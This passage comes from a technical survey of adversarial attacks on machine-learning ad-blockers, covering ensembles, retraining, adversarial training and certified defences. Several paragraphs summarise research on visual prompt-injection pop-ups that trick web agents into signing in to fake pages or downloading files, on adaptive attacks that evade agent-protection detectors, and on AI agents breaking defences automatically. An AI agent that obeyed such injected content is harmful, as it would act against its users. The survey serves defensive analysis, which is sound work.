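so that each step of the attack worked on whichever detector was closest to firing or had the highest reading. The perturbation needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, and remained invisible. Examples made for one detector fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. Some pairs therefore shared few weaknesses, and the joint attack still needed only about 60% more distortion. These were tiny images, and only about 100 from each collection, but an ad network could easily afford an increase of that size.

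Philippon and Gagné (2023) write in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They got better results by training each network on a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, then choosing the class that best fits all the networks' answers. An ad-blocker can't benefit from this, because "ad" and "not ad" can be divided in only one way.

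Averaging several classifiers' scores may make universal perturbations harder to build. *Multi-attacks* (2023) averaged the scores of up to ten small neural networks and looked for a single perturbation that changes the answers on many images at once. As more networks were averaged, the perturbation could successfully attack fewer of 128 images. However, the experiment required different wrong answers for different images, while an ad network wants the same answer, "not ad", for all of them.

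*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) repeats the old argument that attackers must get past several independently trained decision boundaries. It trains each classifier on a different set of features and adds up the answers of a few chosen at random. But independently trained classifiers can still fail on the same input, as the detectors in the 2017 test did. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) found that an ensemble with adversarial training was the strongest of several defences for network intrusion detectors. It measured this with transfer attacks, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker with access to the ensemble.

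### Picking one classifier at random

Random choice has a better theoretical case, because the attacker has to commit to a perturbation before the ad-blocker draws. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when it helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each of two classifiers. Let R be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but has no single perturbation that fools both. If the defence picks each classifier half the time, the best possible attack succeeds with probability

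½ (η₁ + η₂ − R).

This is better than always using the stronger classifier only if R is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) similarly concludes that when people alter their data to get a favourable decision, the classifiers should be accurate, but people should have to game each one differently.

Tramèr and colleagues fooled every undefended ad classifier they attacked at least 95% of the time, so η₁ and η₂ are both close to 1. An attack on a random choice between two such classifiers would therefore succeed at least about half the time, even if no perturbation fooled both. With M classifiers, the minimum is about 1/M, since the attacker can target the one that the defence picks most often. Three networks would let an ad through on at least about a third of page views, and on more if a perturbation that fooled one also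 fooled another.

Honeypots work even better for a publisher, who can put three honeypots on the page, one for each network. If the ad-blocker picks a network once per page, it will always block one of the honeypots. If it picks again for each image, it blocks at least one with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

Random ensembles have also looked stronger than they are because the usual adaptive attack follows the gradient of the average loss, as EOT does, and can miss perturbations that fool one network. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag examined a defence that picks between two networks, the second trained on adversarial examples made for the first. Suppose the two networks' gradients are perpendicular, and fooling either network takes a perturbation of length 1. With a budget of 1.2, a step along the average gradient moves only 1.2/√2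 ≈ 0.85 towards each boundary and fools neither network. A step of the same length aimed at one network would fool that network, and so fool the defence half the time.

The ARC attack targets defences that pick a network at random. It works through the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defence picks most often, and keeps a change only if the defence's average accuracy does not rise. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a defence that picks between two networks had 61.1% robust accuracy against an attack that averages over both. Against ARC it had 40.7%, less than the 45.7% of a single network with ordinary adversarial training.

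They also tested three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the examples made for the others. If no perturbation had fooled more than one network, picking one at random would have kept about two-thirds of its accuracy. The averaged attack left 43.4%, and ARC left 14.9%, so perturbations that fooled more than one network were common, even though examples made for one network rarely fooled another.

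Picking a network at random can still add a little robustness when the networks are already robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) trained each new network against attacks on the whole ensemble. Picking at random from four such networks raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 52.1%. A comparable ensemble that ran all four networks on every image reached the same accuracy with four times the computation. Percival's network takes up less than 2 MB, so an extension could easily store several. *Two is Better than One* (2025) reduces the resources needed by removing connections from larger networks to make twelve compact ones, and evaluates them with AutoAttack and two other standard attacks.

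### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), the best-known recent ensemble and the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested, combines predictions from several layers of a single network. It needs one pass through the network and no adversarial training, so it would suit a browser. Its developers, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, reported that at a budget of 8/255 its robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories.

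A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' answers. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's other scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and takes the third-highest result for each class. This keeps one overconfident layer from deciding the answer. It also masks the gradient, because the output depends on whichever few scores the rule selects.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built their attack on a version that uses a plain average instead. The full attack left 11.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.8% on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack left 47.9%. Each figure comes from 100 test images and is uncertain by several points, but the gap between the two attacks on CIFAR-100 is far larger than that.

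*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains the bug in the first version of this attack, which had reportedly cut accuracy to near zero. Each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the perturbation could grow to 160/255 over 20 rounds. With the perturbation limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, less than half of the original 48%. This doesn't contradict the corrected 13.8%, because Fort tested a stronger version of the defence that combined 54 layers.

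Fort also objected that some successful attacks change what people see as well as the classifier's output. At a lecture, the audience chose from a short list of labels for two attacked images and mostly agreed with the classifier, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If such cases are common, counting them as failures is unfair to the defence. Two images can't show how common they are, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations looked like anything recognisable. They add that an earlier defence, ME-Net, had similarly interpretable perturbations but little robustness. In any case, an ad network wouldn't want a perturbation that makes its client's ad look like something else.

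### Ensembles with secret keys

Some ensembles rely on information the attacker is not supposed to have. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) trained four networks on scrambled images. Each network has a secret key that sets the order for shuffling the values within every 16-by-16-pixel block. At test time, the defence scrambles the image once with each key, runs all four networks, and averages the answers of three or four chosen at random.

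With the keys secret, this ensemble kept 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, and 79.9% with a fifth network. Without the random choice, accuracy fell to 1.5% under Square Attack, which repeatedly submits altered images and uses the resulting scores, so it needs no gradients or keys.

Iijima and colleagues also measured what happens when keys leak, using one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks on the four-network version.

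| Keys the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 98.22% |
| One | 95.65% |
| Two | 27.86% |
| All four | 0.26% |

The attack had no effect without any of the keys, and accuracy on clean images was 98.20%. With all four keys, the attack succeeded almost every time, even though the defence still chose its answers at random.

The bottom row applies to an ad-blocker on the user's machine. The software has to scramble each picture before classifying it, so the keys must be in its files or in memory while it runs, where anyone who installs it can read them. Encrypting the keys would not keep them secret, because the software would also need the means to decrypt them.

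A developer could give users different keys, so that an attacker's own copy would not reveal other users' keys. But each key works only with the network trained on it, so the developer would have to train many networks. If each installation drew at random from a pool of 20, an attacker would need about 72 installations on average to collect them all, and could then minimise the sum of the networks' losses. Nobody seems to have tested whether one faint perturbation can fool 20 such networks at once. Even if it could not, the developer would have to keep training new networks as attackers collected the old ones.

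## Retraining and replacing the classifier often

An ad-blocker's developer can't hide its network from the people who install it, but can replace it often. Din and colleagues proposed this in reply to the attack on Percival. They argued that Percival is small and quick to train, so it could be updated frequently, and attackers would have to start again after every update.

### Percival's retraining experiment

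Din and colleagues demonstrated the idea by training a different network, MobileNetV2, on the pictures they already had. MobileNetV2 is a compact image classifier designed for phones. It reached Percival's usual accuracy after 9 minutes of training on one NVIDIA V100, a data-centre chip. It then correctly classified all the adversarial images that Tramèr and colleagues had made for Percival.

This shows that the old perturbations did not transfer to one other network. Tramèr and colleagues had made them for Percival alone. The sample was also small. Din and colleagues don't give the number of images, but the original test set had only 33 ads large enough for Percival. Even if they used all 33, a perfect score is compatible with a true transfer rate of up to about 9%.

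Nobody attacked the new network directly, so the experiment doesn't show that it is harder to fool than Percival. An attacker would run PGD on MobileNetV2's own weights, and there is little reason to expect the network to withstand that, because Din and colleagues trained it without any defence. Tramèr and colleagues had already hidden every ad from three frame-based classifiers trained without defences, which ranged from under 2 MB to about 250 MB.

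The experiment also changed more than a routine update would. If a developer only continued training Percival's own network, it would retain most of what it had learned, and old perturbations would be more likely to keep working. The developer might therefore need a new design for each release, and new designs may be larger. Din and colleagues claim an advantage from quick downloads, which depends on Percival's small size of 1.76 MB. A standard MobileNetV2 with two classes has about 2.2 million weights, which take up about 9 MB at four bytes each, although compression could reduce that.

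Din and colleagues concede that someone with enough time and expertise might make adversarial images that work across models. They claim that frequent updates make evasion harder and force attackers to keep catching up. Whether that holds depends on how quickly defenders can update the classifier and how quickly attackers can adapt.

### How long an update protects users

The table sets out one round of the race.

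| Step | Who | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new network on existing pictures | Developer | 9 minutes on one V100 |
| Deliver it to users | Developer | Hours, if each copy checks for updates a few times a day |
| Download it | Attacker | 1.4 seconds for 1.76 MB at 10 megabits per second |
| Perturb 40 images | Attacker | About 0.3 seconds, as Kim and colleagues measured on Percival |
| Perturb 100,000 images at the same speed | Attacker | 12.5 minutes |
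| Put the new images online | Attacker | Seconds to days, depending on who serves them |

An attacker can check for a new version every minute, while most users' ad-blockers wait for their next scheduled check, so the attacker will often have the new network before most users do.

Suppose the developer releases a network once a day, users' copies update at random times over the next six hours, and an ad network needs one hour to put new images online. Suppose also that the new images fool both yesterday's network and today's, which the attacker can try to achieve by lowering the sum of the two networks' losses. Users are then protected only from the moment their copy updates until the new images go online. Five out of six users update too late to benefit, and the average protection across all users is five minutes a day.

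If every copy updated instantly, each release would protect users for a full hour. To protect them half the time, the developer would have to release a new network every two hours, which at Percival's size means sending each user about 21 MB a day. The developer would also have to check each release for false alarms before sending it out.

Ad-blockers that use filter lists already update them often. Each new filter rule counters a particular trick, so the publisher has to find another way around it. But when an ad-blocker replaces one ordinary network with another, the attacker can run the same attack program on the new weights.

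### Ads that are slow to replace

Attackers can compute new perturbations quickly, so frequent retraining helps the developer most where attackers are slow to replace ads that are already online. A publisher that covers its pages with a nearly transparent overlay has to replace only one 20 KB file, although optimising a new overlay on hundreds of screenshots takes longer than perturbing a single ad. An ad network that serves images from its own servers can automate the whole process.

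Advertisers are in a weaker position because an advertiser who has sent a finished picture to several ad networks must upload a new one to each and may have to wait for approval. If that takes three days and the developer releases a new classifier every day, the picture is always out of date and evades the ad-blocker only if its perturbation transfers to the current classifier. Frequent updates could therefore hinder individual advertisers while doing little against the publishers and ad networks that lose the most from ad-blocking.

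Publishers can also adapt to users who run different versions. Using a honeypot that only the newest network would block, the page's script could detect which version a visitor's extension uses and load a matching overlay. This wouldn't work against a browser that hides ads without changing the page's code.

### Preparing for a version that does not exist yet

Every release gives attackers another network to study. They can keep the old ones and design a perturbation against all of them together, as they would against an ensemble, hoping it also works on the next release. The perturbation then depends less on the peculiarities of any one version and more on the patterns they share.

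The linear classifier from the first section gives an idea of the gain. A perturbation of 2/255 made for that classifier moves its total by 1.18. Suppose each version has weights of the same average size, spread in a bell curve, and the correlation between the weights of any two versions is 0.2. A perturbation made for one old version then moves the next version's total by only 1.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.24. If the attacker instead follows the average weights of K old versions, it moves the next version's total by

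1.18 × 0.2 × √(K / (1 + 0.2(K − 1))).

With ten old versions this is about 0.45, nearly twice as much as with one. It never exceeds 0.53, however many versions the attacker collects. In this example, old versions help the attacker but can't replace access to the current one. A developer can make them less useful by making successive networks as different as possible, but all the networks still have to recognise the same ads.

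*Post-breach Recovery* (2022) describes a defence for a company that runs a classifier as a service and discovers that the model has leaked. The company replaces it with a new version designed to resist adversarial examples made from any of the leaked versions. This protects the service only until the new version leaks too. Attackers can get every version of an ad-blocker on the day it is released, so an ad-blocker would lose this protection immediately.

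Some attacks still work after the model is changed, even if the attacker hasn't prepared for the change. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested pop-ups that trick AI agents into signing in on a fake page, granting a permission or downloading a file. Pop-ups that had worked on agents running one model were tried unchanged on agents running two others. They still worked in 84 to 95% of runs, averaged over the defences tested. These pop-ups deceive with plausible wording, such as a notice that the user's session has expired, so they should transfer better than faint changes to pixels. A publisher willing to make visible changes to disguise its ads might get a similar advantage.

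### New data takes longer than new weights

Training on existing pictures takes nine minutes, but collecting new ones takes days. Percival's 63,000 pictures came from eight crawls of the web, which ran every 15 days and took five days each. After each crawl, Din and colleagues removed duplicates, which left only 15 to 20% of the pictures, and retrained the network on everything gathered so far. A developer who released a new network every few hours would have almost no new data each time, and networks trained on the same data are more likely to share weaknesses.

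Din and colleagues made Percival more accurate for one Facebook user by training a version of it on that user's ads. The share of ads it caught rose from 70% to 88%, and the share of blocked pictures that were ads rose from 78% to 97%. Personal training would also give each user slightly different weights, which an attacker couldn't simply download. But a personal network that starts from the public one probably keeps many of its weaknesses, and Din and colleagues did not test theirs against attacks.

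Percival's crawler uses the current network to label the pictures it collects. If many ads on the web carried perturbations that fooled this network, the crawler would label those ads as ordinary pictures, and the next network would learn to let them through. To avoid this, the developer would need another source of labels, such as filter lists or people.

Attackers might also tamper with the training data. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this is easiest when users contribute the pictures, as they did for Sentinel. An attacker could submit pictures that give the network a backdoor, training it to overlook any ad that contains a particular pattern. Volunteers can read a proposed filter rule before they accept it, but they can't tell from a picture what a network will learn from it. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this attack.

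### Retraining on collected attacks

A developer can also collect perturbed ads, label them correctly and add them to the training data. These ads target only older versions of the classifier, whereas adversarial training generates new attacks on the network as it learns.

Nobody seems to have published such a test on an ad-blocker, but Zhang and colleagues ran one on WARD-2B, a detector that protects web agents by checking whether a page's content is malicious. They trained it further on their own attack pages. To measure false alarms, they replaced the instructions in the pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the malicious links. They used two kinds of agent, one that receives only screenshots and one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and links.

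| Measure | Screenshots only, before | After | Screenshots and list, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 91.5% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless versions of the same pop-ups | 1.1% | 38.9% | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups from another test set | 0% | 45.6% | 0% | 42.1% |

The retrained detector stopped every attack, but it also rejected a large share of harmless pop-ups, including ones from a collection it had not been trained to recognise as attacks. It had apparently learned to classify pop-ups in general as attacks. Zhang and colleagues could perhaps have reduced the false alarms by adding more harmless pop-ups to the training data, but some attacks might then have got through again.

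The 0% is also weak evidence of how the detector would perform against attackers who respond to the retraining. The attack pages were the standard ones, which were not designed to evade the detector, and Zhang and colleagues mention no separate pages for testing. They had an automated attack that could have provided a harder test, but they don't report using it on the retrained detector. It rewrites a pop-up for up to ten rounds, guided by the defence's responses. Against another detector, SnapGuard, it raised the attack success rate from 15.9% to 80.6% on agents that receive the list.

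On an ad-blocker, false alarms like these would also help publishers. If a network removes nearly half of all harmless boxes that resemble ads, publishers can use such boxes as honeypots without any optimisation. A network that learned something more specific, such as treating a known perturbation pattern as a sign of an ad, could also be abused, because a publisher could put that pattern on an article and wait for the ad-blocker to remove it. Percival already raises false alarms on harmless content that resembles advertising, including posts from companies' own pages on Facebook, and training on disguised ads could make this worse.

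*APEX* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in StackOne, a defence for AI agents. When attackers adapted to it, StackOne rejected more of the agents' actions, which lowered the attackers' success rate but also stopped the agents from completing legitimate tasks.

### Is a new attack still expensive?

Din and colleagues argued that updates make evasion harder, assuming that attackers need time and expertise in machine learning. Neither is much of an obstacle when the update is another ordinary network. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that algorithms such as PGD, which need little compute, break defences against adversarial examples far more effectively than any person could by hand. Expertise matters more when an update changes the kind of defence, for example by adding a random transformation or a purifier, because the attacker then has to work out how to get a useful gradient.

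AI agents can now do part of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break defences on their own. It contains 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that were rewritten as exercises for a self-study course. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and has to return adversarial versions that change each image by no more than a fixed amount. It breaks a defence if the defended model's accuracy on these versions is less than half its accuracy on the clean images. Together, the agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%.

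Most of the difficulty was in the code. In the study's first version, from March 2025, Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages: getting the defended classifier running in a standard form, getting gradients from it, trying a single step along the gradient, and extending that to a full attack. On the research code, the best agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences and the second for 22, and it broke 11. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that version lacked.

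An attacker would avoid much of this trouble with an ad-blocker, because its code has to work on users' machines and an ordinary network supplies gradients without any changes. In 2025, attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Working through all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics card, or about 20 to 45 minutes each. A developer who invented a new defence for every release would probably spend far more on it than an attacker would spend trying to break it.

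The 37% is probably too low for the agents of late 2026, which program much better. Nobody seems to have published newer scores, and the benchmark's online results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Results from 2026 on language models also suggest that automated attacks have improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote attack algorithms that outperformed published ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically adapts malicious instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads. Five defences had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on one agent, but adapted attacks worked against four of them. However, *APEX* tried the same tool on an agent with a different model and found little improvement over the fixed attacks.

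Developers can use coding agents too, both to retrain networks and to devise new defences. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write both the attacks and the defences for a simulated car and a humanoid robot over eight generations. The defending agents found fixes that restored performance on particular tasks, but the experiments did not show that the defences would stay robust. Ad-blocker developers would have a further disadvantage, because they have to release a network before seeing the attacks on it.

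## Adversarial training and certified guarantees

Adversarial training generates new attacks against the network's current weights throughout training, unlike retraining on previously collected attacks. Certified defences prove that no perturbation within a given size limit changes the network's classification of a particular image. Din and colleagues suggested both for Percival but tested neither. Neither Tramèr and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues included them in their experiments on ad classifiers, so the evidence comes from general image classifiers.

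### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst permitted perturbation:

min over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, f_θ is the network with weights θ, ε is the perturbation budget, and E is the average over the training pictures. L is now the network's loss, which is high when the answer is wrong, so the attacker tries to raise it and training adjusts the weights to lower it.

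For an ad classifier, one training step might take 128 labelled pictures and do the following:

1. Give each picture a small random perturbation.
2. Run several steps of PGD in the direction that raises the loss, so that δ becomes δ + α·sign(∇L) at each step.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures with their correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Discard the perturbations and attack the adjusted network with the next 128 pictures.

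In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten attack steps of 2/255 each within a budget of 8/255. They calculate that training with ten steps takes nine times as much compute. The nine-minute training run that Din and colleagues described would take about 80 minutes. But the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one, which makes adversarial training much more practical for an ad-blocker than purification.

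Adversarial training changes which values the linear classifier from the first section relies on. Suppose one colour value averages 0.505 in ads and 0.500 in other pictures. A classifier that adds up thousands of such values can learn a lot from these small differences. But an attacker with a budget of 2/255 can lower the average in ads to about 0.497, which makes the value evidence for the wrong answer. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weights of such values towards zero and makes the classifier rely on larger differences. This makes it harder to fool, but it also loses evidence that would have helped with ordinary pictures.

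### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack and lowers a score if someone finds a better attack. In April 2026, the network by Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. An adversarially trained network from 2018 has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same list, and an ordinary network has 0%.

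MeanSparse, which modifies the leading network after training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack using BPDA reduced that to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls MeanSparse the most robust model, based on its AutoAttack score.

The highest robust accuracy for ImageNet, 71.0% at a budget of 4/255, comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion web images. The best model on RobustBench's ImageNet list reaches 62.12%. Progress on these lists seems to have slowed, since in July 2026 Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on any of them.

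The table compares networks of different sizes. The figures for Swin-L and ResNet-101 come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) and are based on a sample of 1,000 images. File sizes assume four bytes per weight, and the last two rows assume the usual versions of those designs.

| Images | Network | Approximate size | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
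|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-g/14 | 4,050 MB | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 790 MB | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 180 MB | 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | over 1,200 MB | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 45 MB | 8/255 | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 1.9 MB | 8/255 | 80.9% | 43.5% |

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust ones were less accurate by 8.5 points on ImageNet and 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If Percival lost eight points, it would disagree with EasyList's corrected labels on about 11 pictures in 100 instead of 3. The loss could be smaller for a classifier with only two classes.

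Larger networks will not close the remaining gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. People also reach only about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks change what the tiny pictures show.

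### What could a network of 2 MB reach?

Percival's 1.76 MB corresponds to about 440,000 weights. The ResNet-32 in the table is about the same size, so its 43.5% is the nearest comparison. That result is from 2020, and training has improved since. A ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 list trained without generated images has 52.5% robust accuracy, and the similar PreActResNet-18 reached 58.5% with 100 million of them. A network as small as Percival's might gain less from so much data. The smallest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained had 6 million weights, about 14 times as many as Percival, so their formulas are of little use for a network of Percival's size.

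These percentages don't convert directly into a figure for ads. An attack on CIFAR-10 succeeds if the network gives any of nine wrong answers, but an ad classifier can give only one, which should make it easier to defend. However, Percival's pictures have 49 times as many pixels, which gives an attacker more values to change. Adversarial training would probably stop a good share of faint perturbations on a network of this size and let many others through.

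An ad network can also choose which pictures to publish. Suppose an ad-blocker withstands attacks on 60% of ads, and the ad network prepares five versions of each ad with different crops or backgrounds. If the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. In practice their outcomes would be correlated, so the chance would be lower.

Some users could run a much larger robust network. Swin-L would be about 190 MB if stored at about one byte per weight, as Minus is, although a developer would have to check that the compression did not weaken it.

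### Changes that the training did not include

Adversarial training trains a network only against the perturbations that its inner step searches. Wang and colleagues list results for networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget and also tested with ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets. A ConvNeXt-B had 55.8% robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, 44.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, and 21.2% at an ℓ1 budget of 75. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so a budget of 75 is enough to turn 25 black pixels white. Wang and colleagues' own largest network reached 70.4% for ℓ2 and 46.7% for ℓ1. The three budgets are not equally strong, but the results show that protection against faint changes across the whole image does not guarantee protection against large changes in a few places.

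Movement is a bigger gap in these defences for ad-blocking. If an ad with black letters on a white background shifts by one pixel, a reader would not notice, but some pixel values at the edges of the letters change by the full 255 levels, more than 100 times a budget of 2/255. Gupta and Passerone's (2025) survey of defences, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, treats shifts and rotations as a separate test from adversarial perturbations.

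The added rows that defeated average hashing also move the picture. If an advertiser adds three transparent rows to the bottom of an ad 100 pixels high, and Percival stretches the result to 224 rows, the ad's lower edge ends up 6.5 rows higher than it would without them. Average hashing cannot benefit from adversarial training because it has no weights to train.

Overlays are a partial exception. The 99% transparent overlay that Tramèr and colleagues placed over whole pages stays within a training budget of 4/255. A 95% transparent overlay could change each pixel value by almost 13/255, exceeding that budget. The page might look slightly tinted, but some publishers would accept that.

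A developer could train against several kinds of change at once, by letting the inner step pick whichever kind raises the loss most:

max over k: max over δ in S_k: L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where S₁ might contain faint changes, S₂ shifts and S₃ added rows. Each kind makes training more expensive and takes up some of a small network's limited capacity, and the attacker can still look for a kind that is not on the list. Tramèr and colleagues expected this problem, and they also pointed out that training costs far more than generating an attack.

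### Honeypots

Adversarial training also uses perturbed versions of harmless images to train the network not to classify them as ads. This helps against a honeypot made by slightly altering an ordinary photograph. But a publisher can start from anything, such as a nearly blank box, and alter it by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues consider robustness to such inputs even harder to achieve than robustness to hidden ads.

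Reznik and colleagues found many images on which robust networks are confidently wrong. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the four disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each network agreed with people about half the time, compared with about 86% for the majority of the other participants. The networks' average had to be 50%, because each person's choice matched exactly one of the two disagreeing networks. The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

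The generator kept these pictures fairly natural. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment without that limit, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The pictures on which robust networks disagreed there were often unrecognisable to people. A publisher wants something similar, an image that means nothing to a visitor but that the network classifies as an ad. The search for the 1,008 pictures used no gradients, so masking gradients would not have prevented it.

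A developer could add blank boxes and random patterns to the training images, along with adversarial versions of them. That would defeat the most obvious honeypots, but nobody can list every harmless thing a web page might contain.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, since a better attack may always turn up. Randomised smoothing does. The ad-blocker makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the answer "ad", and p is more than half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

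R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud by the perturbation's length. If the boundary between "ad" and "not ad" is flat and lies at a distance d from the picture, the share of the cloud on the "ad" side is Φ(d/σ). Moving the cloud by d towards the boundary leaves exactly half on each side. Setting p = Φ(d/σ) gives the formula d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any network.

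For an ad classifier, take σ = 0.25, which is noise of about 64 levels, and p = 0.99. The radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. A change of 2/255 to all 150,528 values of a picture has a length of

√150,528 × 2/255 ≈ 3.04,

about five times the radius. (Percival's input has a fourth channel, which would make the length greater still if an attacker could change it.) Even a change of one level everywhere has a length of 1.52. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the attack that beat Percival, or even the faintest change to every value that an ordinary image file can store.

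Classifying more copies would not help much. The ad-blocker can only estimate p from the copies it classifies. If it classifies all of 1,000 copies as "ad", then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. Reaching 3.04 with the same noise would take around 10³⁴ copies. More noise would work in principle, but σ would have to be about 1.3, which is more than the full range from black to white. A network might still detect large shapes by averaging over many pixels, but it would lose small print such as "Sponsored".

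Speed is just as serious a problem. At 11 milliseconds per copy, 1,000 copies take 11 seconds, and a page with 100 pictures would take 18 minutes if the browser classified them one by one. A developer could calculate guarantees in advance for sample ads and let the browser vote with fewer copies, but the browser would then sometimes misclassify a borderline picture by chance.

Shrinking the pictures first, by averaging neighbouring pixels, would make the guarantee more useful. Each value could still change by at most 2/255, but there would be fewer values to change. At 42 by 42 pixels, a change of 2/255 everywhere has a length of about 0.57, just inside the radius of 0.58. The network would then have to recognise 99% of the noisy copies of a thumbnail-sized ad. It could not read any small print, and Percival's accuracy at 224 by 224 pixels is a poor guide to how well this would work.

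A certified answer can also be wrong, because the guarantee covers only its stability. If an attacker changes an ad by more than the radius and the smoothed classifier labels it "not an ad", the classifier may certify that wrong label. A blank box that the network mistakes for an ad can have a large certified radius.

Other methods give guarantees for ℓ∞ budgets directly. Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer and calculates lower and upper bounds on each value under any permitted perturbation. If "ad" still has the highest score in the worst case, no permitted perturbation can change the answer. The one network on the CIFAR-10 list that RobustBench labels as verifiably robust has 32.24% provable accuracy at 8/255, and only 44.73% clean accuracy. An ad-blocker could run such a network at normal speed, but its low accuracy would make it hard to use.

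### Guarantees for object detectors

A page-based ad-blocker can't take a simple majority vote, because its detector returns boxes with positions and confidence scores. Chiang and colleagues proposed median smoothing for this case in 2020. The detector processes many noisy copies of the screenshot, and for each number in its output the defence takes the median. If a perturbation has a length of at most r, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original results:

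Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ).

With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, the bounds are the 16th and 84th percentiles. An ad is certain to stay above the detection threshold of 0.5 if its confidence exceeds 0.5 in at least 84% of noisy copies. The same calculation gives a limit on how far the edges of the box can move. The detector may return different numbers of boxes for different copies, so the defence also needs a consistent way to match boxes across copies.

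The gap between guarantee and attack is wider for screenshots. The detector of Tramèr and colleagues takes an image of 416 by 416 pixels, and an overlay that changes every value by 1% has a length (L2 norm) of about 7.2. The strip below the ads on the BBC's pages covers much less of the screen, but its change of 3/255 still has a length of about 1.2 after the screenshot is shrunk. At 650 milliseconds per screenshot, processing 1,000 copies would take almost 11 minutes.

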